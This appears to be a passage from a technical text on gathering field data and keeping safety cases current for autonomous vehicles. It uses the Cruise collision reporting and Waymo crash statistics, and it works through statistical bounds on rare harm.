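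A second detector can run offline on the company's computers. Because it doesn't have to respond within a fraction of a second, it can be larger and slower than the one in the vehicle, and it can use images from after the event as well as before. It can search far more video than people can watch, but the company has to pay to upload and process it. If the developers trained both detectors on similar images, they will probably miss the same unusual objects.

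People have to check at least a sample of the second detector's results, and they can recognise objects that neither detector learned to find. At two minutes per clip, 1,000 clips take one person about 33 hours. Reviewers get tired, and they can't see what the cameras didn't record. They should first watch the video without the software's labels, which might influence them. Two people should review some of the same clips so the company can measure how often they disagree.

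Reports from the public and the police can reveal a failure that no sensor recorded. In October 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media. Such reports are easy to collect, but they depend on somebody noticing the event and reporting it. They can also be wrong. Early news stories about the San Francisco collision blamed the taxi for the first impact and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention it.

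Fixed cameras at junctions can show people whom a parked van hides from the vehicle, and the city's signal records can show whether a delivery robot crossed on red. The company needs the city's cooperation, a lawful way to handle images of bystanders, and closely matched clocks. A two-second clock error could make a legal crossing look like a crossing on red. Cities also tend to put cameras at busy junctions, so the footage provides little evidence about quiet streets.

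### Triggered recording and random samples

Storing all raw data from a large fleet is expensive, so companies often save a recording only when something triggers it, such as a collision, hard braking or a call for help. These triggers capture dramatic events well but miss failures that nothing in the vehicle reacts to.

NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The agency found gaps in the crash data that the cars sent to Tesla, which mostly covered crashes in which airbags or similar restraints had deployed. In its review of national data for 2021, NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so a count based on airbags alone would miss more than four in five of them.

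The same difference can distort a comparison. In one quarterly report, Tesla listed one crash per 1.00 million miles for its cars without Autopilot, next to a national average of about one per 670,000 miles. If airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes in the national figure, the national average for airbag crashes would be one per 3.7 million miles, and Tesla's rate would look worse than the average instead of better. Tesla also counts crashes in which other restraints deploy, so neither comparison is sound.

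The invented delivery robot shows how a recording trigger can hide a failing assumption. Suppose the safety case allows the robots to enter on red at most once per 10,000 crossings. In one month they make 20,000 crossings, and on 200 of them, all at night, the classifier mistakes an advertisement for a green light. The robots save video only if they brake hard, touch something or call an operator. The classifier's confidence score is high, so the robots don't call, and the streets are nearly always empty, so they rarely brake hard or touch anything.

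| | Crossings | Entries on red |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered a recording | 199 | 1 |
| Triggered nothing | 19,801 | 199 |
| All | 20,000 | 200 |

An engineer watches every triggered recording from 20,000 crossings and finds one entry on red. This suggests a rate of one in 20,000, half the safety case's limit of one in 10,000. But the true rate is one in 100, a hundred times the limit.

Now suppose the robots also save video of 500 crossings chosen at random from those that triggered nothing, and the engineer compares them with the city's signal times. The chance of finding at least one entry on red is more than 99%, and the expected number is five. Each sampled crossing represents 19,801 / 500, or 39.6, so five entries on red give an estimate of

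1 + 5 × 39.6 = 199.

The engineer might find fewer by chance. Even one entry on red in the sample would suggest about 40 in the month, twenty times the limit.

A random sample will usually miss a rare event. If the fleet had one serious collision in the month, a sample of 500 crossings out of 20,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including it, so the company also needs triggers. It should label each recording with the reason for saving it, because random and triggered recordings can't simply be averaged together. If engineers suspect that darkness matters, they can sample more crossings at night, as long as they give each one a smaller weight when they estimate the total.

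The selection also has to stay random in practice. A robot could draw a random number before each crossing to decide whether to save the recording. If its storage fills up on busy evenings and it drops some of the chosen recordings, the sample will contain too few of the crossings where errors are most likely.

### Near misses, demands and context

A company that uses near misses as an early warning first has to define them. One common measure is the time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres from a robot and approaching at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The company might record every case below two seconds.

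The robot can record near misses only with cars it has detected, so the count can fall because its perception has worsened. Analysts should therefore check a falling count against video or outside reports before treating it as an improvement.

A near-miss record should also include what prevented the harm. If the robot noticed the car and stopped, the near miss is some evidence that a barrier works, but if the driver swerved, it is evidence against the barrier. For test vehicles with a human supervisor, Koopman and Wagner suggest tracking the ratio of near misses to accidents that the supervisor prevented.

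Engineers need to count the demands on each function, including those it handled correctly, because demands can be far more frequent than accidents. Every scrape against a bollard is a demand on the software that locates an impact, and a mechanic can compare the side recorded in the log with the mark on the bodywork. If the side in the log was wrong for five out of 50 scrapes, the company would have a reason to doubt that software before anyone was hurt. An ordinary stop at the kerb can test whether the map has the lane's edge in the right place. Cruise described the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so a count of injuries could not have revealed either weakness beforehand.

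The circumstances in which data is collected matter as much as the amount. Koopman and Wagner warn that road tests can give misleading results if the software changes partway through or if the vehicle drives only "easy" miles. Lee and colleagues add that an outside supplier may update an AI model without telling the company that uses it. The vehicle should therefore save the software and model versions with each record, since it may be impossible to determine them later.

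Maintenance details can rule out a cause as well as suggest one. Cruise had recalibrated the taxi's right front camera on the morning of the collision. The work order gave the times and noted that calibration tests had confirmed the repair. Exponent reviewed the maintenance records and found no fault that had contributed to the collision.

A useful record of an event contains:

- raw sensor data from before and after the event, with times from a synchronised clock
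- what the software detected and decided, and the action it took
- the versions of the software and map, and the latest calibration of the sensors
- the location, light, weather and traffic
- the reason for saving the record
- the outcome, checked against an outside source where possible

Even good individual records can form a poor body of evidence. In *DevOps Safety*, Cassel, Beckman and colleagues argue that developers should plan data collection as part of the product, so that the data can later serve as evidence in the safety case. The criteria below can guide that plan and help a reviewer judge the data collected.

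| Criterion | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Could the same fault cause the failure and hide it? | Compare a sample with a source outside the vehicle |
| Coverage | Do the data include the difficult conditions in the operational design domain? | Compare the share of operation at night, in rain and at complex junctions with the share in the records |
| Completeness | Are any records missing, and is the loss random? | Match trips in the schedule with trips in the database |
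| Traceability | Can an analyst get from a reported figure back to the raw data and software version? | Pick ten events from a report and find their recordings |
| Stable definitions | Has anyone changed what counts as a failure or near miss? | Apply the old and new definitions to the same month |
| Timeliness | Do the data reach someone who can act on them soon enough? | Measure the delay from an event to its first review |

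### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes of the collision, but it ended before the taxi moved forward again. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the taxi's data. By then, a contractor's photographs of the scene had been in the incident database for four hours, and they included a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. An engineer had also worked out the movement from other data and told colleagues at 3:45.

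The company's first statements relied on incomplete information. Its press office drafted a statement that the taxi had come to a complete stop right after the impact. Senior staff discussed the dragging that morning, but the press office still told reporters the same thing into the afternoon.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators on 3 October, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise released. The staff at those meetings planned to play the full video and answer questions about it, but did not mention the dragging themselves. At the meeting with NHTSA, connection problems interrupted the video, and the regulators did not see the taxi move. When they asked whether the sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, a Cruise manager answered yes. Exponent later found that the software had briefly detected the pedestrian's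 legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the taxis, said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting believed they had shown the full version, but one agreed with the department. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that the full video was shown, but did not interview the regulators. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise staff said they had shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them.

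NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October. The written report that Cruise filed that day omitted the dragging, although the form called for details from before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who wrote it did not know about the dragging. For the next report, due after ten days, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's condition. The paralegal found nothing new in the incident database and reported that there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

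Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead them. A year later, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that postpones prosecution and requires a safety compliance programme.

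Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report, and that the company file corrections as it learns more. Someone with technical knowledge would then have checked the paralegal's work. But two lawyers who received his first draft already knew that the taxi had moved, and the report still left it out. Some staff believed that the form required only a description of the collision itself. A specific question, such as "Did the vehicle move after the first contact?", would have made the movement harder to omit, and someone could have checked the answer against the wheel-speed data.

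## How much operation it takes to support a claim about rare harm

Even a complete and accurate record can be too short to support a claim about rare harm. Human drivers average millions of miles between pedestrian injuries, so we can't tell whether Cruise's five million miles before the San Francisco collision were a good record without doing a calculation.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose that injuries occur independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

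e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n.

If the true rate were above this limit, a record with no injuries would have been less than 5% likely. For five million miles, the limit is 0.6 injuries per million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes figures that imply a rate of about 0.34 for human drivers on the streets where its cars drive. So even before the collision, Cruise's record could not show that its taxis injured fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

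Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, because the upper limit after one event is about 4.74/n. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take about five billion miles to show the difference.

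The requirement also changes with the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The 2022 rate lowers the requirement to 224 million miles, while a rate of 1.2 would make it 250 million. A company can therefore reach the target sooner if people start to drive more dangerously, even if its own cars haven't improved.

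### Assumptions that operation can test sooner

Many assumptions in a safety case concern things that happen far more often than deaths. If a function works with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To support the claim "works in at least 99% of demands" at 95% confidence, engineers need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

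so they need 299 successes in a row. If one demand fails, they need 473 demands in all.

The table applies this to the invented delivery robots, with 20 calls to a remote operator each day and 20,000 crossings a month.

| Claim | Demands needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An operator answers at least 99% of calls within ten seconds | 299 calls | 15 days |
| A robot enters on red at most once in 10,000 crossings | 29,956 crossings | Six weeks |
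| A robot seriously injures someone at most once in ten million crossings | About 30 million crossings | 125 years |

The company can learn within weeks whether operators answer too slowly or robots misread signals, if it checks the crossings against the city's signal times. At this fleet size, it will probably never have enough crossings to test the injury rate directly.

Testing each barrier separately takes far fewer demands than testing the whole system, but it provides no evidence that the barriers fail independently. If their failures were independent, three barriers that each work 99% of the time would all fail together on one demand in a million. The company could then test each barrier on 299 demands, 897 in total, instead of waiting for three million demands on the whole system. But one cause can produce several failures, as on the third Watchkeeper to crash, where the same moisture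 very probably blocked both airspeed tubes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-event bound does not use evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests done before operation began. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, can include that evidence. It starts from a partial prior belief, such as a confidence θ that the system has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure, and derives the most pessimistic conclusion that belief allows.

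For this belief, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) reports, Strigini and Povyakalo proved in 2013 that the least favourable starting distribution has only two points. It puts probability θ on a failure probability of zero and the rest on a single value, x. A large x would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny x would do little harm in future. The worst x is small enough to have stayed hidden for n demands and large enough to threaten the next m. The chance of getting through those m demands is at least the minimum, over all x, of

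[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n].

John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, gives a numerical example. If engineers are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and it has handled n demands without failure, the formula gives at least a 92.7% chance that it will handle another 10 × n without failure. An engineer who started with no information, and treated every failure probability as equally plausible, would put that chance at only about 9%.

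Most of the 92.7% comes from the prior belief. A system without faults never fails, so 90% confidence that a system has no faults already implies at least a 90% chance that it will survive any number of demands. The past record adds less than three percentage points. The result is a worst case only for someone who accepts the 90%. Rushby expects less prior confidence for self-driving cars than for conventional systems, because established assurance methods do not work well on deep learning. He does not expect the cars' record to be free of failures either.

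For a car, a belief about the accident rate is more realistic than a belief that it has no faults. Suppose that engineers have confidence θ that their fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, p. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at p/10 and the rest just above p, where a record without deaths does least to rule it out. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the fleet must drive

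n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (0.9 × p)

miles without a death. With RAND's value of p and a prior confidence of 90%, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 76 million. With a prior confidence of 50%, it is 300 million, more than in RAND's calculation. This fits the conclusion of Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

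### Building confidence in stages

Bishop and colleagues turned the method into a deployment plan they call "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that they link each stage to a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. With Rushby's factor of ten, a million miles without failure would support ten million more, and the 11 million driven by then would support another 110 million. A serious fault would be more likely to appear while few cars were on the road. But the plan still needs the initial confidence, and a single failure disproves the belief that the system has no faults.

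Koopman and Wagner also favour small pilot deployments that use field data to reduce the remaining uncertainty, but they warn that a successful trial can leave many rare events unseen. Their hypothetical developer collects 100 million miles of road data. If 1,000 kinds of dangerous event each occurred on average once per 100 million miles, about 368 kinds would be missing from those data, yet the deployed fleet would meet one of them about every 270,000 miles. Rushby reports hearing of a set of scenarios in which 26 covered half of all pedestrian accidents and another 5,287 were needed to cover the other half.

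### Mixed conditions, new cities and dependent events

The calculations so far treat the accident rate as a single number, but a car may be much safer on a sunny day than in heavy rain. The model in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) estimates the share of miles driven in each driving condition and the chance of an accident per mile in that condition. Multiplying the two for each condition and adding the products gives the overall rate.

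In his example, a fleet of five vehicles drives 500 miles without an accident in five conditions. The example's accident rates are far higher than those on real roads. His starting distributions and data give the following averages.

| Condition | Expected share of miles | Share driven | Accidents per 1,000 miles, initial estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
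| 2 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles because the fleet drove much more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous. In a model with a single rate for all conditions, the same 500 miles would have lowered the estimate.

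Popov uses the example to criticise conservative Bayesian inference. Without accidents, the method's prediction is slightly more optimistic than his model's, so it is not conservative. After two accidents in 500 miles, it becomes too pessimistic to be useful. The first objection is sound, but it concerns the use of a single accident rate. The method guards against a wrong choice of prior distribution, but not against a wrong model of how accidents happen. Popov's alternative needs enough miles in each condition and a reliable record of which condition the car was in.

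Popov suggests predicting performance in a new area by combining the fleet's accident estimates for each condition with the mix of conditions expected there. In his example, a vehicle that drives 45% of its miles in condition 1 would have about 3.2 accidents per 1,000 miles, compared with 1.8 for a vehicle with the same software that drives 7% of its miles in that condition. The prediction fails if the new area has a condition the fleet has never driven in, such as snow, or if streets with the same condition label are more dangerous there.

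Dependent events make a record less informative than its length suggests. One fault can affect a thousand cars that run the same software, so they are not a thousand independent trials. People's results can be correlated too. Suppose 300 calls to a remote operator came from 30 evenings, ten calls each, and the results within an evening have a correlation of 0.5 because the same staff were on duty. A standard correction divides the number of calls by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent calls. If operators answered all 300 promptly, the record would support a claim that they answer roughly 95% of calls promptly, not 99%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may depend on one another.

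### Evidence from earlier software versions

A software update can change the accident rate, and researchers and companies disagree about how much the miles driven before it still count. The strictest view is that they count only for the version that drove them. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, question whether field tests can feasibly validate a system with frequent releases. Koopman and Wagner expect that repeating a full road campaign for each update would cost too much. Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need about 16 months without a software change to drive RAND's 275 million miles with one version.

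*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarises work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who carry over evidence from before a change under explicit assumptions that the change improved the system. This makes the disagreement easier to settle because the company has to defend a specific claim about the update. Regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, can support that claim. They offer less protection against a new fault in a situation nobody tested, and an update that reduces accidents overall can still introduce such a fault.

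Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a trend across updates, fitting software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (occasions when a human driver took over during testing). A trend can show that a development programme is improving, but it is weak evidence about the latest update, which may not follow the trend.

Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles in its comparison with human drivers. It argues that dividing them by version would reduce statistical power, and that most of the miles are recent. It also notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before deployment to decide whether a particular release is safe.

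Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose one version had ten times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes and ran for a month, about 17 million miles. It would have about two such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none. Two more crashes would lower Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes only from 95% to 91%. A company that counts an old version's miles must also count its accidents, since leaving them out would make the service look safer than it is.

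### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from more than 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. No other company has published comparable mileage data, so Waymo's record is the best current test of how far field data can support a claim about rare harm.

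Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator of automated vehicles. It counts crashes in which something touched the car, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked. The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeway travel. Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police reports and official mileage data, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

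A comparison of crash rates also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares its rate with the rate of crashed human-driven vehicles. Comparing it with the rate of crashes instead would make Waymo's rate look about 1.8 times as high relative to that of human drivers.

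| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, about 80 with an airbag deployment and about 183 with any injury. The table's intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts and treat the human rates as known, so they leave out errors in the comparison. One possible source of error is the correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which Waymo puts at 32% of the total based on a national estimate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

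The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The reduction for rear-end crashes was only 48%.

In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, because it had none. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The result is encouraging, but any confidence about Atlanta rests mostly on data from the other cities. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper confidence limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national rate that RAND used. With one fatal crash, the limit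 would be 1.75.

### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. A Poisson interval for that reduction runs from about 59% to 75%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

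IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but for a different outcome and a longer period than IIHS used. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's weaker result in that city.

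The study's method and judgement are independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that Waymo files. IIHS is also critical of the federal reporting system. Only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the rest by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies, but it does not measure how often they crash.

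Insurance claims provide another partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

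One objection to these comparisons is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Before deployment, it compares its software with a model of such a driver. Waymo's reply justifies the comparison group, but a safety case with a higher standard than the average human driver needs other evidence.

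Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust the human crash rates for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison is therefore biased against Waymo if its cars drive more at night than people do, and in its favor if they drive less. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also consider the data incomplete.

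### What a low crash rate leaves untested

Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses its crash comparison with human drivers as a check afterwards. The comparison is strong evidence that, despite any false assumptions in the safety case, the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. It does not show which assumptions were false.

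A dangerous fault could make little difference to the total number of injury crashes. If a false assumption caused one injury crash every ten million miles, it would account for about 27 of Waymo's 183. Correcting it would change the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 85%, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the figure. Engineers would have to look at the individual crashes to find the fault.

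An assumption can also be false without leading to a crash, if a barrier, another road user or luck prevents the harm. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, as Waymo's cars have done, does not change the crash rate. To test the assumption that its cars stop for school buses, a company has to count their encounters with stopped buses. If the cars stop correctly at 299 in a row, under representative conditions, the company can claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, but protecting children may require much higher reliability.

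## What to do when an assumption fails

In October 2025, Waymo's engineers were trying to find out why its cars had begun to pass stopped school buses more often. An operator that discovers such a problem has to act before fully understanding it. It needs to confirm the data, judge the immediate risk, restrict or stop operation if necessary, find the cause, change the system or its operating conditions, revise the safety case, and check that the change worked. These steps often overlap. For example, the operator may have to restrict operation while it is still checking the data.

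### Whether to keep operating

Bad data, such as mismatched clocks or events entered twice, can cause a breach. An engineer can often find such errors within hours by looking at the raw recordings of a few events. Checking the data before restricting operation makes sense if the indicator often gives false alarms and the hazard rarely injures anyone. If the hazard could kill someone, the operator should restrict operation first, and lift the restriction if bad data turns out to have caused the breach.

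To judge the immediate risk, the operator has to estimate how much harm could occur before a remedy is in place. A rough formula is

H = d × p × h × t,

where d is the number of demands per day, p is the share of demands on which the function fails, h is the chance that a failure injures someone, and t is the number of days until the remedy. Suppose the invented delivery robots make 20,000 crossings a month and enter on red once in 100 crossings. If one such entry in 1,000 seriously injures someone and the remedy takes a month, the expected number of serious injuries is 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.2. The safety case allows one serious injury in ten million crossings, which is 0.002 a month, so the expected harm is a hundred times the allowance. The value of h is usually the hardest to estimate, because an operator that has seen a few failures and no injuries knows little about it.

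The operator can then choose among several responses, or combine them.

| Response | What favours it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep operating and watch more closely | Little expected harm, a breach that could easily be chance, a remedy within days | People stay exposed if the estimate is wrong |
| Restrict hours, places or weather | Failures that cluster in conditions the operator can avoid | Failures continue if the pattern is wrong |
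| Add human supervision | A fault that people can notice in time | Supervisors need training and still miss things |
| Return to the previous software | Failures that began with an update | Faults that the update corrected come back |
| Stop the fleet | Possible serious harm and no known pattern | Users lose the service |

Waymo has restricted its service while it worked on final remedies for other faults. It tightened its weather limits and changed its maps because its software could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving because the software could let cars enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

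Rolling back software is harder on privately owned cars than on a website. In *Continuously delivering safety cases*, Sivencrona (2025) points out that a manufacturer can't do it at scale while someone is on the highway. He wants updates that are reversible and install either completely or not at all. A robotaxi company can update its own cars while they are parked, but it still has to check whether the older version is safe where the cars now drive.

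When the operator imposes a restriction, it should also decide what evidence would justify lifting it. Otherwise, it may lift the restriction as soon as somebody complains about lost revenue. After the school-bus incidents, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) which processes could lead it to ground its fleet, restrict operation or change the operational design domain. For each incident, NHTSA also asked whether Waymo had grounded any vehicles, why, and what it had done before returning them to service. Others could use these questions to check their own plans.

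### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The date of the first failure is often a good clue to the cause. If the failures began with a software release, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare the results. If some failures happened before the release, it can't be the only cause. Engineers should therefore list every known failure and mark the ones that the suspected cause explains. They can reasonably stop looking once it explains them all, but if some are still unexplained, fixing that cause may leave another in place.

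The remedy depends on how far the cause extends. Suppose an advertisement behind a signal has misled the robots' classifier. The company could ask the owner to move the advertisement, which would help at once but leave the classifier with the same weakness at other junctions. It could keep the robots away from junctions with illuminated advertisements, which takes little testing but requires an up-to-date list of those junctions. Retraining the classifier might solve the problem everywhere, but it takes longer and can introduce new errors. The company may well keep the robots away from those junctions while it retrains the classifier.

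The company might also conclude that the assumption was stricter than necessary and relax it. This is legitimate if the top claim still holds with the new value. But relaxing the assumption is also the easiest way to stop the field data from violating it, so someone who doesn't benefit from the decision should approve it.

### Dynamic safety cases

After a change, the company has to revise every part of the argument that relied on the old assumption. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, propose a repeating cycle of four activities for this. Engineers identify the parts of the argument whose support is uncertain, monitor data relevant to those parts, analyse the data to update their confidence, and respond. They prepare part of the response in advance as update rules, each linking a condition in the data to a part of the argument and an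 action.

For the delivery robot, one rule might be:

- Condition: more than 1% of the last 1,000 calls to a remote operator waited longer than ten seconds.
- Part of the argument: the sub-claim that a robot that cannot read the signal waits at the kerb and calls an operator, and every claim above it.
- Action on the argument: mark these claims as in doubt.
- Action for staff: send the engineer responsible for the sub-claim an urgent task to check the call logs and the staffing.
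- Action on the system: reduce the number of robots in service until calls are answered promptly again.

The monitors that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive from a safety case could supply the conditions for the rule. An ordinary dashboard might show the same late calls, but the engineer would have to work out which claims they affected and who should respond. With the rule, the company makes those decisions while nobody is under pressure. Software can automatically mark a claim as in doubt, but an engineer has to decide whether a new argument is sound. A rule covers only failures that somebody foresaw.

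Some researchers want the system to complete part of the safety argument during operation. Schneider and co-authors describe conditional safety certificates, modular safety arguments with several variants. The system completes the certification at runtime, when it can detect which conditions hold. They demonstrate the idea on a platoon of cooperating vehicles. A truck might have one argument for following closely while its radio link works and another for keeping a longer gap when it doesn't. The system can then switch variants without waiting for engineers, but only if they wrote and checked a suitable one beforehand.

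*Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* proposes monitors that detect when the system is exposed to an unknown hazard. The monitor triggers an immediate safety reaction, which would protect people on the current trip. It also starts a redesign and an update, which would lead to a correction for later trips.

### How companies update safety cases

In their review *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021), Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found that industry updated safety cases by hand. An engineer has to search the argument for every element a change might affect, and can easily miss one when there are hundreds. The work is also slow. If a company releases software every two weeks but needs a month to revise the safety case, the safety case will always describe an older version.

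Tools could do part of the search. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tagging the parts of the argument and expressing each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula. For example, "The classifier was tested at night" could become "the test set contains at least 5,000 night images, and the error rate on them is below 0.1%". Software can recheck this formula after every change. It can't determine whether 5,000 images are enough, so engineers still have to review the formula when the streets or the robot's task change.

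There is little newer evidence that practice has caught up. Much of the recent work concerns DevOps, which combines software development and operation so that companies can release changes quickly and learn from their use. Nouri, Berger and Torner (2022) interviewed industry experts about the difficulties of continuous monitoring and deployment in automated driving. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* and concluded that several problems still had to be solved before DevOps could be safe for such vehicles. Sivencrona's slides list traceability and compliance checks among the features of a good automotive software pipeline, but they describe an aim and don't show that companies have stopped doing the work by hand.

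### Checking that the change worked

Engineers can begin testing a remedy by running the new software on recordings of the failures. A failure that recurs shows that the remedy doesn't work. Success is weaker evidence, because the engineers used the same recordings to design the remedy. They also need to test it on recordings they haven't used, in trials on a closed track and, finally, with data from operation.

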